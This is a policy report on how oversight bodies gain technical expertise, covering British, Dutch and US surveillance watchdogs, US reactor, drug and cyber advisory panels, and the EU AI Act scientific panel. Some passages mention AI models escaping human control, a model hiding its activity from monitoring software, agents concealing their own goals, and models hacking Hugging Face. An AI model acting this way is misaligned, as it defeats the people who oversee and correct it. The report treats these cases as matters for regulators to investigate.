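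Secrecy can also make the work worse. An evaluator who finds something odd in a classified transcript cannot send it to the professor who wrote the testing software if the professor lacks clearance. If she misreads it, only the few colleagues with the same clearance can correct her, and they may share her assumptions. The NSA's false description of its phone-records alert list went uncorrected for more than two years under similar conditions.

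VandeHei reports, without naming sources, that the NSA has slowed down some unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a dangerous model, misread a test or treated one company more harshly than another. The companies may know, but they have reasons not to quarrel with the government in public.

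Still, some secrets deserve protection. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The government and the companies kept this quiet for months, then warned the public in December and urged organisations to upgrade their encryption. Publishing the methods in the summer would have helped attackers before most organisations could respond. But an earlier warning without the methods might have given defenders more time, and outside cryptographers had no chance to argue for one.

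### Ways to manage with fewer clearances

The easiest remedy is to split the team so that most staff work on open tests and a small cleared group handles the secret ones. This lets a body hire foreign researchers and put new recruits to work at once. But when a secret test goes wrong, the engineer who built the software may not be allowed to see how it failed, though she can sometimes reproduce the fault with harmless data. CAISSI's taskforce uses a version of this approach by borrowing people whom other agencies have already cleared.

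Interim decisions save less time than they seem to, because permission to start work doesn't by itself give someone access to secrets. About 80 percent of American workers in vetting can start before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, though only about half of agencies supplied data. In spring 2026 these early decisions took an average of 11 days for the Secret tier and 24 for the Top Secret tier. The United States also grants interim clearances that give some access, but these do not normally cover compartmented information. If the full investigation later finds a problem, the holder will already have seen the material.

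Britain makes exceptions too, but it is hard to know how many. A member of Parliament asked how many people had worked in the Foreign Office in 2025 under "Fit and Proper Person" exemptions without the clearance they needed. The government declined to comment (UK Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026).

Clearing outside experts in advance would help in an emergency. Within the US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, moving an existing clearance to a new organisation takes up to two days. But a British applicant needs a sponsor to confirm that their role requires clearance, and the sponsor owns the clearance, so a professor cannot get one just in case it is needed later. An AI body could get around this by appointing a dozen academics to small standing roles as reviewers, much as some surveillance overseers use cleared panels.

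The Federation of American Scientists proposes research centres such as MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as assessors. These centres already have security clearances, secure buildings and technical staff, but they depend on government contracts, often with the department that includes the NSA. They would probably catch technical mistakes, but it is less certain that they would publicly contradict an important customer.

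The most promising remedy is to make two versions of a test, one classified and one open. DualChem, which Scale AI built with CAISSI, suggests what the open version could look like. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale keeps the questions secret but has published general results for about 30 frontier models. The models got about half of the questions right, and the best scored 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models often answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

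An open test may leave out the steps that make a weapon hard to build, which could make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Cleared staff could check for this by running the open and classified versions on the same 30 models. If the rankings match, outsiders can put some trust in the open test, and if they differ, the overseer can say so without revealing any questions. In Britain, a board similarly published yearly reports on the work of a cleared centre that examined Huawei's telecoms equipment.

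## How do intelligence watchdogs obtain technical expertise?

An expert with a security clearance is useful only if she is present when overseers decide what the secret material means. In intelligence oversight, judges and politicians make most of these decisions, and few of them have worked with computer networks. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court twice approved collection it had misunderstood, and judges in other countries run the same risk whenever an agency asks to hack a server or tap a cable.

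In Britain, the judges who review surveillance requests can consult a panel of part-time experts. In the Netherlands, the board that rules on each request includes a technical specialist. In the United States, a judge can call in an expert when she thinks she needs one.

| Oversight body | Who has the technical expertise | What they can examine | Is their view binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), UK | Part-time panel of outside experts | Questions from the judges, and agencies' systems during inspections | No |
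| TIB, Netherlands | One of three board members, and some staff | Requests to tap, hack or intercept | Yes |
| CTIVD, Netherlands | Its staff and some outside experts | Operations during and after the event | In some areas, since 2024 |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, US | Outside experts, appointed case by case | What the court shares with them | No |
| Senate Intelligence Committee, US | Advisory group of outside experts | Programmes the committee asks about | No |
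| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, US | Staff, and one board member until January 2025 | Counterterrorism programmes | No |
| Intelligence and Security Committee, UK | One of nine members is an engineer | Secret material from the agencies | No |

### Britain's part-time panel

British agencies need two approvals to intercept someone's calls or hack a phone. A minister decides first, then a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, reviews the decision. The Judicial Commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects the roughly 600 public authorities that use covert powers, from MI5 to local councils.

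Parliament expected these judges to need technical help, so the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* provides for a Technology Advisory Panel. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads IPCO, can appoint as many members as he thinks it needs. The panel advises on how technology is changing and how agencies could intrude less on people's privacy. The judges are free to ignore its advice, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*.

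In 2024 the panel had six members from universities, government and industry. Its chair, Muffy Calder, is a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, and in January 2026 IPCO reappointed her for two years. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, members received a daily rate and worked an average of 25 days each that year, with a half-time civil servant as their secretary. At that rate, six members would supply 150 days a year, about two-thirds of one full-time job.

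Panel members spend some of that time inside the agencies. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists inspections they joined at MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the National Crime Agency and two police forces. They went to advise the inspectors and to see how the agencies' technology works in practice, which a professor cannot learn from published papers. IPCO carried out 393 inspections that year, so the panel can only have joined a small share of them.

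The panel's influence is hard to judge because much of its advice is too sensitive to publish. In 2019 it gave what IPCO called "crucial support" to an investigation of a serious compliance failure. This was probably the inquiry into how MI5 stored intercepted data, which became public that year, though IPCO's report does not name the organisation in that passage.

Its work on AI is easier to trace. Panel members helped IPCO draft a definition of which uses of AI by police and intelligence agencies fall within its remit. The definition covers AI that agencies use to prepare applications for covert powers, analyse the data they collect, or decide what to keep and delete. It includes AI features in ordinary office software, which an inspector could easily overlook. Inspectors began using the definition to identify relevant cases.

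In April 2025 the panel also published a guide to judging whether an AI model is a suitable and justified tool for a particular investigation. IPCO points out that the guide does not replace the legal test of proportionality. A judge must still decide whether the benefit of using a power justifies the intrusion.

### What the panel cannot fix

In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain assessments, the first time any public authority had done this. The commissioner challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024, but technical skill would not have helped him review them before then.

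IPCO has also complained repeatedly that the computer systems for handling intercepted material are outdated and that nobody has a coherent plan to replace them. It can only urge the Home Office to act. The Home Office also sets IPCO's budget, and for 2025/26 it provided £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before, so IPCO had to slow an upgrade of its own warrant system.

Its duties have grown without extra funding. They now include overseeing how GCHQ decides what to do about the vulnerabilities it finds in technology. A judge could hardly assess those decisions without technical advice.

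### A technical member who helps to decide

In the Netherlands, a minister must approve a request by the civilian or military intelligence service to use its most intrusive powers, and then the TIB, a three-member review board, has to agree. If the TIB rules that the minister's approval was unlawful, the service may not go ahead. In an emergency, the service can start with the minister's spoken permission, but it must destroy what it has collected if the TIB later rules against it. The services used this emergency procedure in 2.9 percent of cases in 2025.

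Two of the board's three members have long experience as judges or in similar posts, and the third is a technical specialist. In 2025 the members were Anne Mieke Zwaneveld, Eric Druijf and the engineer Otto Vermeulen. When the service requests the use of a power, they ask whether it is necessary, whether it does more harm than its purpose justifies, whether a milder power would do, and whether the service has aimed it as narrowly as possible. The request must also meet the law's formal requirements.

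Most of these questions are partly technical. The harm from tapping a cable depends on how many other people's messages it carries, and the harm from hacking a machine depends partly on whether the hack could crash it or leave it open to other intruders.

In a 2025 case, the military service's request to hack a target did not describe the specific technical risks, although TIB already knew of some that the service could have described. TIB ruled that neither it nor the minister could make an informed judgement without that information, and the service lost its permission. TIB does not say who noticed the omission, but a technical member is there to find this kind of gap, which three judges might have missed because nothing in the request was obviously wrong.

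The workload leaves little time for such checks. Requests rose by more than 30 percent in 2024, to 4,445 (TIB, 2025), and reached 4,615 in 2025, or about 18 per working day. If Vermeulen worked full time and read every request, he would have less than half an hour for each. Legal and technical advisers therefore prepare the decisions. The whole organisation had 17 people at the end of 2025 and a budget of €2.15 million.

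### When the Dutch board got the facts wrong

The board's decisions used to be final. Since July 2024, a temporary law has allowed ministers to appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, in certain cases that mostly concern countries with offensive cyber programmes. The defence minister has appealed once, and won.

The Council of State annulled that ruling in May 2025 because the board had misunderstood how much the minister's permission covered and how the service planned to reduce the data it collected. The board's reasoning about proportionality therefore rested on incorrect facts, and it had to decide again. Even a board with a technical member can misread what an agency is proposing, much as the American court did. The Dutch mistake came to light within months because the minister had a reason to point it out, which an agency does not have when the misunderstanding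 works in its favour.

Appeals also slow some of the board's decisions, because it now has to write out every part of its legal reasoning in case the Council of State reviews it. Parliament has asked the government to look into allowing appeals against the board's other rulings too, according to the Dutch interior ministry's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

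In another case, a service applied under the temporary law to extend an operation that had been running for years. The board saw that it would have to refuse, so it suggested that the service apply under the ordinary law instead. It approved that request immediately, so the operation could continue. This was practical, and the board says it had national security in mind, but a critic could fairly ask whether an overseer should advise an agency on how to get the overseer's approval.

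### Does a technical member make a board stricter?

The Dutch TIB ruled 206 requests unlawful in 2025, or 4.5 percent. British Judicial Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024. They considered about 7,200 applications they could have refused, according to IPCO's breakdown by type of power, so they refused less than 0.2 percent. The Dutch rate looks about 25 times as high.

Much of this gap comes from procedure. The British judges asked the applicant for more information in 93 cases, and most of these applications then succeeded, some after changes. The Dutch board can ask questions too, but it also refuses many requests that the services later correct. It eventually approved almost 70 percent of the requests it had first ruled unlawful. Counting all British refusals and requests for clarification as objections raises the British rate to about 1.5 percent, a third of the Dutch rate.

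Avoidable mistakes, such as missing information, explain some of the rest. They caused more than a quarter of the civilian service's unlawful requests in 2025 to fail, and the board attributes them partly to the service cutting back its internal legal checks. The two countries also have different laws, and the British figures include the police. The numbers therefore can't show whether having a technical member makes the Dutch board stricter.

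The board changes what the services do. In 60 cases the service either gave up or failed again to get approval, so the board permanently blocks roughly one operation a week. Some services got approval only after narrowing a request, for instance by using the power in fewer cases.

The board has had less effect on cable interception, which collects large amounts of internet traffic from people under no suspicion. The board has said for two years that the results fall short of the services' high expectations. In 2025 the services tapped more points and put more staff on the work, but the board still saw little relevant information. It takes this into account when the services ask for extensions, but it has not stopped the programme.

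### The watchdog that checks afterwards

The TIB rules on a service's stated plans, and a separate body, the CTIVD, checks what the service did. The CTIVD employs technical specialists as well as lawyers and can look directly into the services' systems. In 2025 it revived a circle of outside experts whom it consults.

For most of its history the CTIVD could only report and recommend. The services had complained that the 2017 intelligence law held them back, as the TIB reminded parliament in December 2025. The temporary law moved some checks from before an operation to during and after it, and gave the CTIVD binding powers over those checks. The CTIVD's new tasks include monitoring the technical risks of hacking during an operation. Monitoring at that stage suits hacking because a hacker often cannot know in advance which machines she will have to pass through.

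Splitting oversight between the TIB and the CTIVD has drawbacks. The two bodies and the services disagree about the scope of one of the law's provisions on automated data analysis, and the services have held off using a related power. Both bodies want a single overseer that follows an operation from the first request to the deletion of the data.

### Experts an American judge may call in

Congress gave the surveillance court access to outside advisers in 2015, after the public learned how much the court had approved based only on what the government told it. The court must keep a list of at least five people with security clearance who can serve as *amicus curiae*, or "friend of the court". It must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, and it may appoint someone solely for technical advice at its discretion.

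The court has used the advisers, most of them lawyers, in only a small fraction of the hundreds of applications it decides each year. In 2024 Congress made it normal practice to appoint one for the court's yearly review of Section 702, the law under which the NSA collected bundles of messages. This should help most with technical questions, because that review covers the rules for a whole programme.

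Such an adviser probably would not have prevented the court's earlier mistake about the alert list, because nothing in the NSA's description would have led a judge to call an engineer. An adviser could have saved Judge Bates some time in 2011, but only after the government had disclosed the bundles. The weakness of the American design is that a judge has to recognise a technical question before she can ask anyone to answer it.

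The Senate Intelligence Committee has relied on a similar arrangement. In the late 1990s it set up a Technical Advisory Group of outside scientists and industry specialists, who reviewed the NSA and urged it to modernise as communications moved to digital networks. The group gave senators a view of the agency from outside it, though its reports are classified and its effect on spending is hard to separate from other pressures on the NSA to change. The group could not help Senator Rockefeller in 2003, because the White House would not let him discuss the new surveillance programmes even with his own staff.

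### An American board with one member left

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes for their effects on privacy. It should have five members from both parties, who serve six-year terms. It can examine secret programmes in detail but can only make recommendations.

The board's best-known success was its 2014 recommendation to end the phone records programme, which it found lacked a sound legal basis and had contributed little to counterterrorism investigations. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. Edward Snowden's leaks had already made the programme unpopular, but the board, unlike most of the programme's critics, had seen the secret evidence for its usefulness.

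Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and former deputy chief technology officer at the White House, was a member of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. In January 2025 the White House dismissed him and the board's two other Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who was due to leave anyway. The White House gave no reason, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group. The dismissals left the board with one part-time member, Beth Williams, a Republican.

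With one member, the board lost its quorum and could no longer start or finish projects, though its staff could continue approved ones, according to The Record. The board had worked without a quorum for long periods before. In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, it prepared for losing it again by adopting rules that let its staff keep publishing reports.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 federal judge Reggie Walton declared their dismissals void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). But Williams was still the board's only member in April 2026, when it published a staff report supporting Section 702.

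Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, dismissed that report as the work of a former Trump appointee, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board's spokesperson called it a professional staff report. Both descriptions may be right. The staff may know the programme as well as they did in 2024, but no member from the other party, and no computer scientist on the board, had a chance to object before the report came out.

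The dispute was still in court in November 2026, when James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that it could affect other agencies too. It also matters in Europe, since the EU allows companies to send personal data to the United States partly because the board checks how American agencies treat it. LeBlanc told Just Security that Europeans were worried about this. Williams has discussed the board's continuing role with the EU's justice commissioner, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*.

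### A committee whose staff work for the government

The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members, who can see highly classified material. At least one member, Baroness Brown of Cambridge, has a strong technical background. She is a fellow of both the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. But the members are busy politicians who depend on their staff to find the documents and prepare the questions.

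Those staff belong to the Cabinet Office, which also controls the committee's budget, even though the committee oversees parts of that department. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) lists a Cabinet Office address for the press officer.

After a 2013 reform, the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) had the equivalent of 15.1 full-time staff and £1.84 million a year. By 2024/25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to 9 staff and £1.425 million, while the organisations the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The ISC says that at times it could not carry out its legal duties. Its chairman, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards for its independence, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*.

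The committee asked for 15 extra staff for a limited period. The deputy prime minister agreed shortly before the 2024 election, but officials did not act before Parliament dissolved, so the committee had to ask the next government. By December 2025 it had permission and was recruiting. Jarvis (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, confirmed the larger budget. Negotiations over whether the staff should leave the Cabinet Office altogether were still under way in February 2026, when the minister Darren Jones answered questions about them (Hansard, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026).

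Even during the shortage, the committee secured changes to a 2024 surveillance law, including limits on which public bodies could force telecoms companies to hand over communications data. It also investigated the agencies' use of cloud computing, a much more technical subject. The prime minister received that report in January 2026 and replied in March, but both documents are secret, as Starmer (2026) told Parliament in *Intelligence and Security Committee*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well the committee's nine politicians and depleted office understood the subject.

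### Which designs put a technical person where decisions are made?

Only the TIB has a technical specialist among the people who rule on each request. Felten had an equal say on the American board, but the board could not stop a programme, and the president could remove him. IPCO's panel has a wider range of knowledge than one engineer, and it sees the agencies at work. But it usually becomes involved once a judge or inspector already suspects that something needs explaining.

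The American court's two mistakes suggest that giving a technical expert a seat on the deciding body is not always enough. A technical member might have caught the misunderstanding about bundled messages. But to find the error about the alert list without relying on the NSA, she would have needed access to the agency's systems, the kind of access the CTIVD has in the Netherlands.

UK AISI has far more technical staff than any of these watchdogs and can examine models directly, but like the British panel, it can only advise. Giving its engineers a say in whether a developer may release a model would require legislation. They would also need enough time to review each model, which the Dutch board lacks with only half an hour per case.

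The Dutch government plans to merge the TIB and the CTIVD under a new law expected in the summer of 2028. A technical member of the merged body could approve a hack and later check in the service's systems whether it was carried out as described. The government has not yet decided how the new body will work, including whether its board will keep a technical seat.

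## When do advisory panels add understanding?

Putting an engineer on a decision-making board, as the Netherlands did, requires legislation. An advisory panel is easier to arrange because the experts can stay in their jobs and the overseer's powers don't change. Britain's surveillance judges consult one, and in June 2026 the European Commission appointed another for frontier AI.

An advisory panel can tell overseers things they didn't know. It can also make a decision they have already made look better informed than it was. The panel's rules affect which happens.

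### Choices to make before appointing anyone

An advisory panel is more likely to point out what a regulator has overlooked if the panel can choose its own subjects. Suppose an AI regulator wants advice on whether a developer's safeguards are strong enough. If the regulator picks the experts, it can leave out its critics. If it also picks the question, it can ask whether the developer followed its own testing plan, and get a reassuring answer even if the plan was poor.

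The experts also need evidence that the developer hasn't published. Without it, they can't tell the regulator much that other well-informed outsiders couldn't. Because they have other jobs, they need somebody to read the documents and find the odd results for them. The regulator's own staff may do this well, but they may also share its assumptions.

Publishing a panel's advice makes it harder for the regulator to ignore, though the public version may have to leave out secrets. Requiring the regulator to reply also helps, because it then has to find a reason for disagreeing.

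The table compares four panels. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the drug committees advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacks for the US Department of Homeland Security. The fourth is the EU's scientific panel under the AI Act.

| | Reactor committee | Drug committees | Cyber board | EU AI panel |
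|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | NRC | FDA | Homeland Security | European Commission |
| Who sets the agenda | The law, the NRC and the committee | FDA | White House and Homeland Security | Mostly the AI Office, but members can start alerts |
| Confidential evidence | Yes | Yes, for the drug under review | What companies and agencies agreed to share | Up to three members per task, if the AI Office agrees |
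| Staff | Its own, within the NRC | FDA's | Homeland Security's | The Commission's |
| Published advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for secrets |
| Overseer's response | Written reply from NRC staff | Free to ignore the vote | None required | Decision on an alert within two weeks |

### Reactor experts who write public letters

In 1956, the reactor committee told the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that there was not yet enough information to be sure a new type of reactor could run safely at a site near Detroit. The commission allowed construction anyway and tried to keep the committee's letter confidential. The dispute led Congress to write the committee into law the next year. The law required the committee to review applications for power reactors and required its reports to be public.

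The panel's members are part-time experts who serve four-year terms with support from a small staff. They can see companies' trade secrets and take up safety questions that nobody has referred to them.

In 2020 the committee reviewed a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which slows the chain reaction. In some accidents the water would boil, leave the boron behind and condense as almost pure water. If that water flowed back into the core, the chain reaction could restart. The committee pressed this point in the spring, and NuScale changed the design so that more boron would mix into the returning water. In July the committee supported the design but warned that operators recovering from an accident might still push water with too little boron into the core.

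The NRC employed many nuclear engineers of its own, but the committee's members could spend their time on one difficult accident and had no licensing deadline to meet.

The law protects the committee's existence better than its resources. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on novel or noteworthy issues.

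### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. In difficult cases it can call a committee of outside experts, who question the company and the agency's reviewers in public and usually vote. There have been hundreds of votes, so researchers can count how often the FDA decided differently from its committees.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, which covers 2008 to 2015, found that the FDA departed from the recommendation in 22 percent of cases. It was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of these, largely because committees make far more favourable recommendations than unfavourable ones, which gives the agency more chances to be stricter. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are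 divided* (2019), the FDA was stricter after 23 percent of favourable recommendations and more lenient after 19 percent of unfavourable ones, so it was only slightly more cautious than its advisers.

Whether the FDA appears stricter or more lenient than its advisory committees also depends on when researchers stop counting. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings held between 2010 and 2021. One year after the committees voted on new drugs, the FDA had departed from 30 of the 215 votes, and in 22 of those 30 cases it had not approved a drug that the committee supported. By November 2022, only five drugs with committee support were still unapproved, but the FDA had approved 20 that committees had voted against.

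Many of these later approvals may have been reasonable, because companies often come back with new evidence. Among approved drugs, the median time to approval was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. But the FDA asked committees to vote again at only eight meetings, so in most cases the committee never got to judge whether the new evidence resolved its objection.

Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's actions matched 88 percent of advisory panel votes. The agency was also asking for fewer votes, as the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

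FDA advisory panels held only seven votes in 2025, and the agency went against three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs that panels had voted against and rejected one that a panel had supported. Seven votes are too few to show that the agency now disregards its panels' advice. It matters more that the agency has largely stopped consulting them. Financial analysts quoted by BioSpace attributed the lack of new meetings to a September 2025 decision to phase out panel meetings on individual drugs.

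### Do members' financial ties change their votes?

The doctors best qualified to judge a new drug have often worked for drug companies. Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined almost 16,000 votes from about 380 FDA meetings over 15 years. According to a press release from The Milbank Quarterly, which published the study in 2014, panel members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote in its favour, but those with ties to several companies did not. An expert with ties to several companies may depend less on any one of them, and some of those companies may be competitors.

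Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, described research concluding that members' conflicts of interest had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. A committee can reach the same majority even if one or two members are biased. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence about members. The evidence about public speakers at the meetings was much clearer. The odds that a speaker would support the drug were three to six times as high if the speaker had financial ties.

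Some financial ties are easy to miss because the money goes to an organisation rather than to the panel member. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, many of whom help run advocacy groups. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

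An AI panel faces the same difficulty, since a developer may fund a member's university lab or give it free computing power. The Pham-Kanter result suggests that experts who depend on one developer are the greatest concern. Because there are so few frontier developers, an expert who works with the industry may well work with only one of them.

### A board of officials and executives

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021. Its members were officials from agencies such as the NSA and FBI, along with people from cybersecurity and technology companies. They all had full-time jobs elsewhere, and the board had no power to demand documents.

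The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, published in April 2024, covered a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge the digital passes that give users access to their email. They got into accounts at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

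The board also caught an error that a less expert body might have accepted. In September 2023 Microsoft had published an explanation saying that the hackers probably got the key from data saved after a software crash. It later realised it had no evidence that the data contained the key, but did not correct the explanation until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft's president told Congress that June that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

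The mix of members made this possible, but it also created conflicts of interest. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was an executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft. She stood aside from the Microsoft review, so the board did that review without one of its most experienced people. An AI board that included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have members standing aside in almost every important case.

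The board couldn't fully control what it investigated either. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into federal agencies through a supplier's software. The board instead first reviewed a flaw in a widely used piece of free software, and it never produced a SolarWinds review.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. One committee, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was then investigating how Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had got into American phone companies. The board existed only by executive order, so the department needed no vote in Congress to dismiss its members.

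### Sixty experts for the AI Office

The EU's panel has a firmer legal basis, because the AI Act requires the panel to exist. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts after a public call, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each EU member state and each of the other three countries gets up to three experts, and at least one if it has a suitable applicant. Experts serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

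The panel was legally due to start in August 2025, but Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reported that the Commission was still looking for members. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

The members are impressive, however. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's choice of chair. The members include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian who is one of the founders of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to advise OpenAI on policy. The AI Office couldn't hire either of them as ordinary staff, because those jobs require EU citizenship. Eleven of the panel's members come from outside the countries that share the four-fifths quota, one fewer than the maximum.

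During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish a declaration of interests that covers close family. The rule on contracts leaves the Commission a lot to interpret. A strict reading might exclude Marius Hobbhahn, for instance, because he co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for developers.

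The rule requires independence from developers but not from the AI Office. The Commission's list of members, last updated in November, includes Alessandro Abate, whom the office had by then appointed as its chief scientific adviser. If he is still a member, he advises the office from both inside and outside.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. Under the AI Act, the panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the strictly regulated "systemic risk" category.

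A panel member who finds that a model can hide its activity from its monitoring software may want the developer's internal test results to see how serious this is. To request them, a member leading one of the panel's tasks needs the backing of 20 members, a third of the panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission asks the developer, and the answers go only to the member leading the task and up to two colleagues.

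An alert then needs 31 votes, a majority of the whole panel. At least 28 of those votes would have to come from people who had not seen the confidential results. They would have to trust the three colleagues who had. That may be reasonable, but it leaves the rest of the panel less able to catch a mistake.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, starting when it considers the alert complete. It may close the alert without acting. It must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information, but the regulation doesn't explicitly require reasons for closing an alert. It should require them, because an overseer most needs to explain itself when it dismisses an alert that 31 experts support.

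The pay rules also favour work the AI Office wants. Members get travel expenses, and a fee if they lead or contribute to a task the office has requested. An expert who investigates a model on her own initiative gets no fee, even if she discovers a serious danger. Paying for a few days of such work each year would cost little.

The regulation sets no minimum number of days and requires only "the necessary effort". If all 60 members worked 25 days a year, the average on Britain's surveillance panel in 2019, they would provide 1,500 days, or the work of nearly seven full-time staff. That would be a substantial addition to a safety unit of about 40.

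On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about AI models escaping human control. It then contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents, including what the companies had changed as a result. The panel first met in person on 23 November, for its second regular meeting. Members were still working out the scope of their first projects, including ones on evaluations and on chemical and biological risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

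### Do panels just lend authority to decisions already taken?

The FDA's record gives critics some support. The agency cites favourable committee votes to bolster its credibility, as it did when it authorised the COVID-19 vaccine for children. It also decides when to convene a committee and what to ask it. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, interprets the earlier findings as a sign that the FDA uses committees to gain legitimacy but avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. In 2025 the FDA held two "expert panels", on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone treatment for menopause, which medical experts criticised as one-sided.

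Even the 88 percent agreement rate doesn't show that advisers influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers might predict what the agency was going to do anyway, or that the agency might arrange the meeting to get the answer it wants.

A panel can also make a weak decision harder to defend. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers had voted against it almost unanimously. Three of them resigned, and critics of the approval could cite the public votes. An agency that only wanted cover for its decisions would probably have chosen a different committee.

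The reactor and cyber cases are better evidence of added understanding, because the experts raised a specific point and a company changed a design or corrected a public statement. The AI Office could create similar evidence by recording its own view before it consults the panel and later publishing that view alongside the panel's advice. If the panel never changes the office's mind over several years, it is probably adding little besides legitimacy.

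### Can part-time experts keep up with AI?

A frontier model may have a successor within months, whereas a drug stays the same while a committee reviews it and a reactor design takes years to license. The EU panel held its special meeting almost three months after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

Part-time panels can work faster than that. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and is co-chaired by Bengio, assessed the same hack in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published on 21 September, about two months after the hack became public. The panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. That distinction is useful to a regulator because better network security would fix only the first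 problem.

These experts can probably keep up with the technology more easily than many officials, since some of them test new models in their day jobs. They are more likely to run short of time and access. An expert who gives a panel two days a month can explain what a strange test result means, or spot a question nobody has asked, but she can't monitor 30 developers.

FDA committees partly solve this by adding temporary voting members who know the subject of a particular meeting (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*). That works only if the agency can appoint them quickly. In May 2025, a hiring freeze kept such specialists off a cancer committee that had four drug applications to discuss, and an FDA insider told BioSpace the result was "absolute chaos".

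The EU panel already has enough specialists to do something similar with its own members. It could keep groups of three on call for subjects such as hacking or biological weapons, with their conflicts of interest checked and their secure access arranged in advance. When the next model escapes from a test, one of these groups could start reading the developer's logs within days, if the AI Office is willing to request the logs.

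## Can inspectors or testers inside the company supply the competence?

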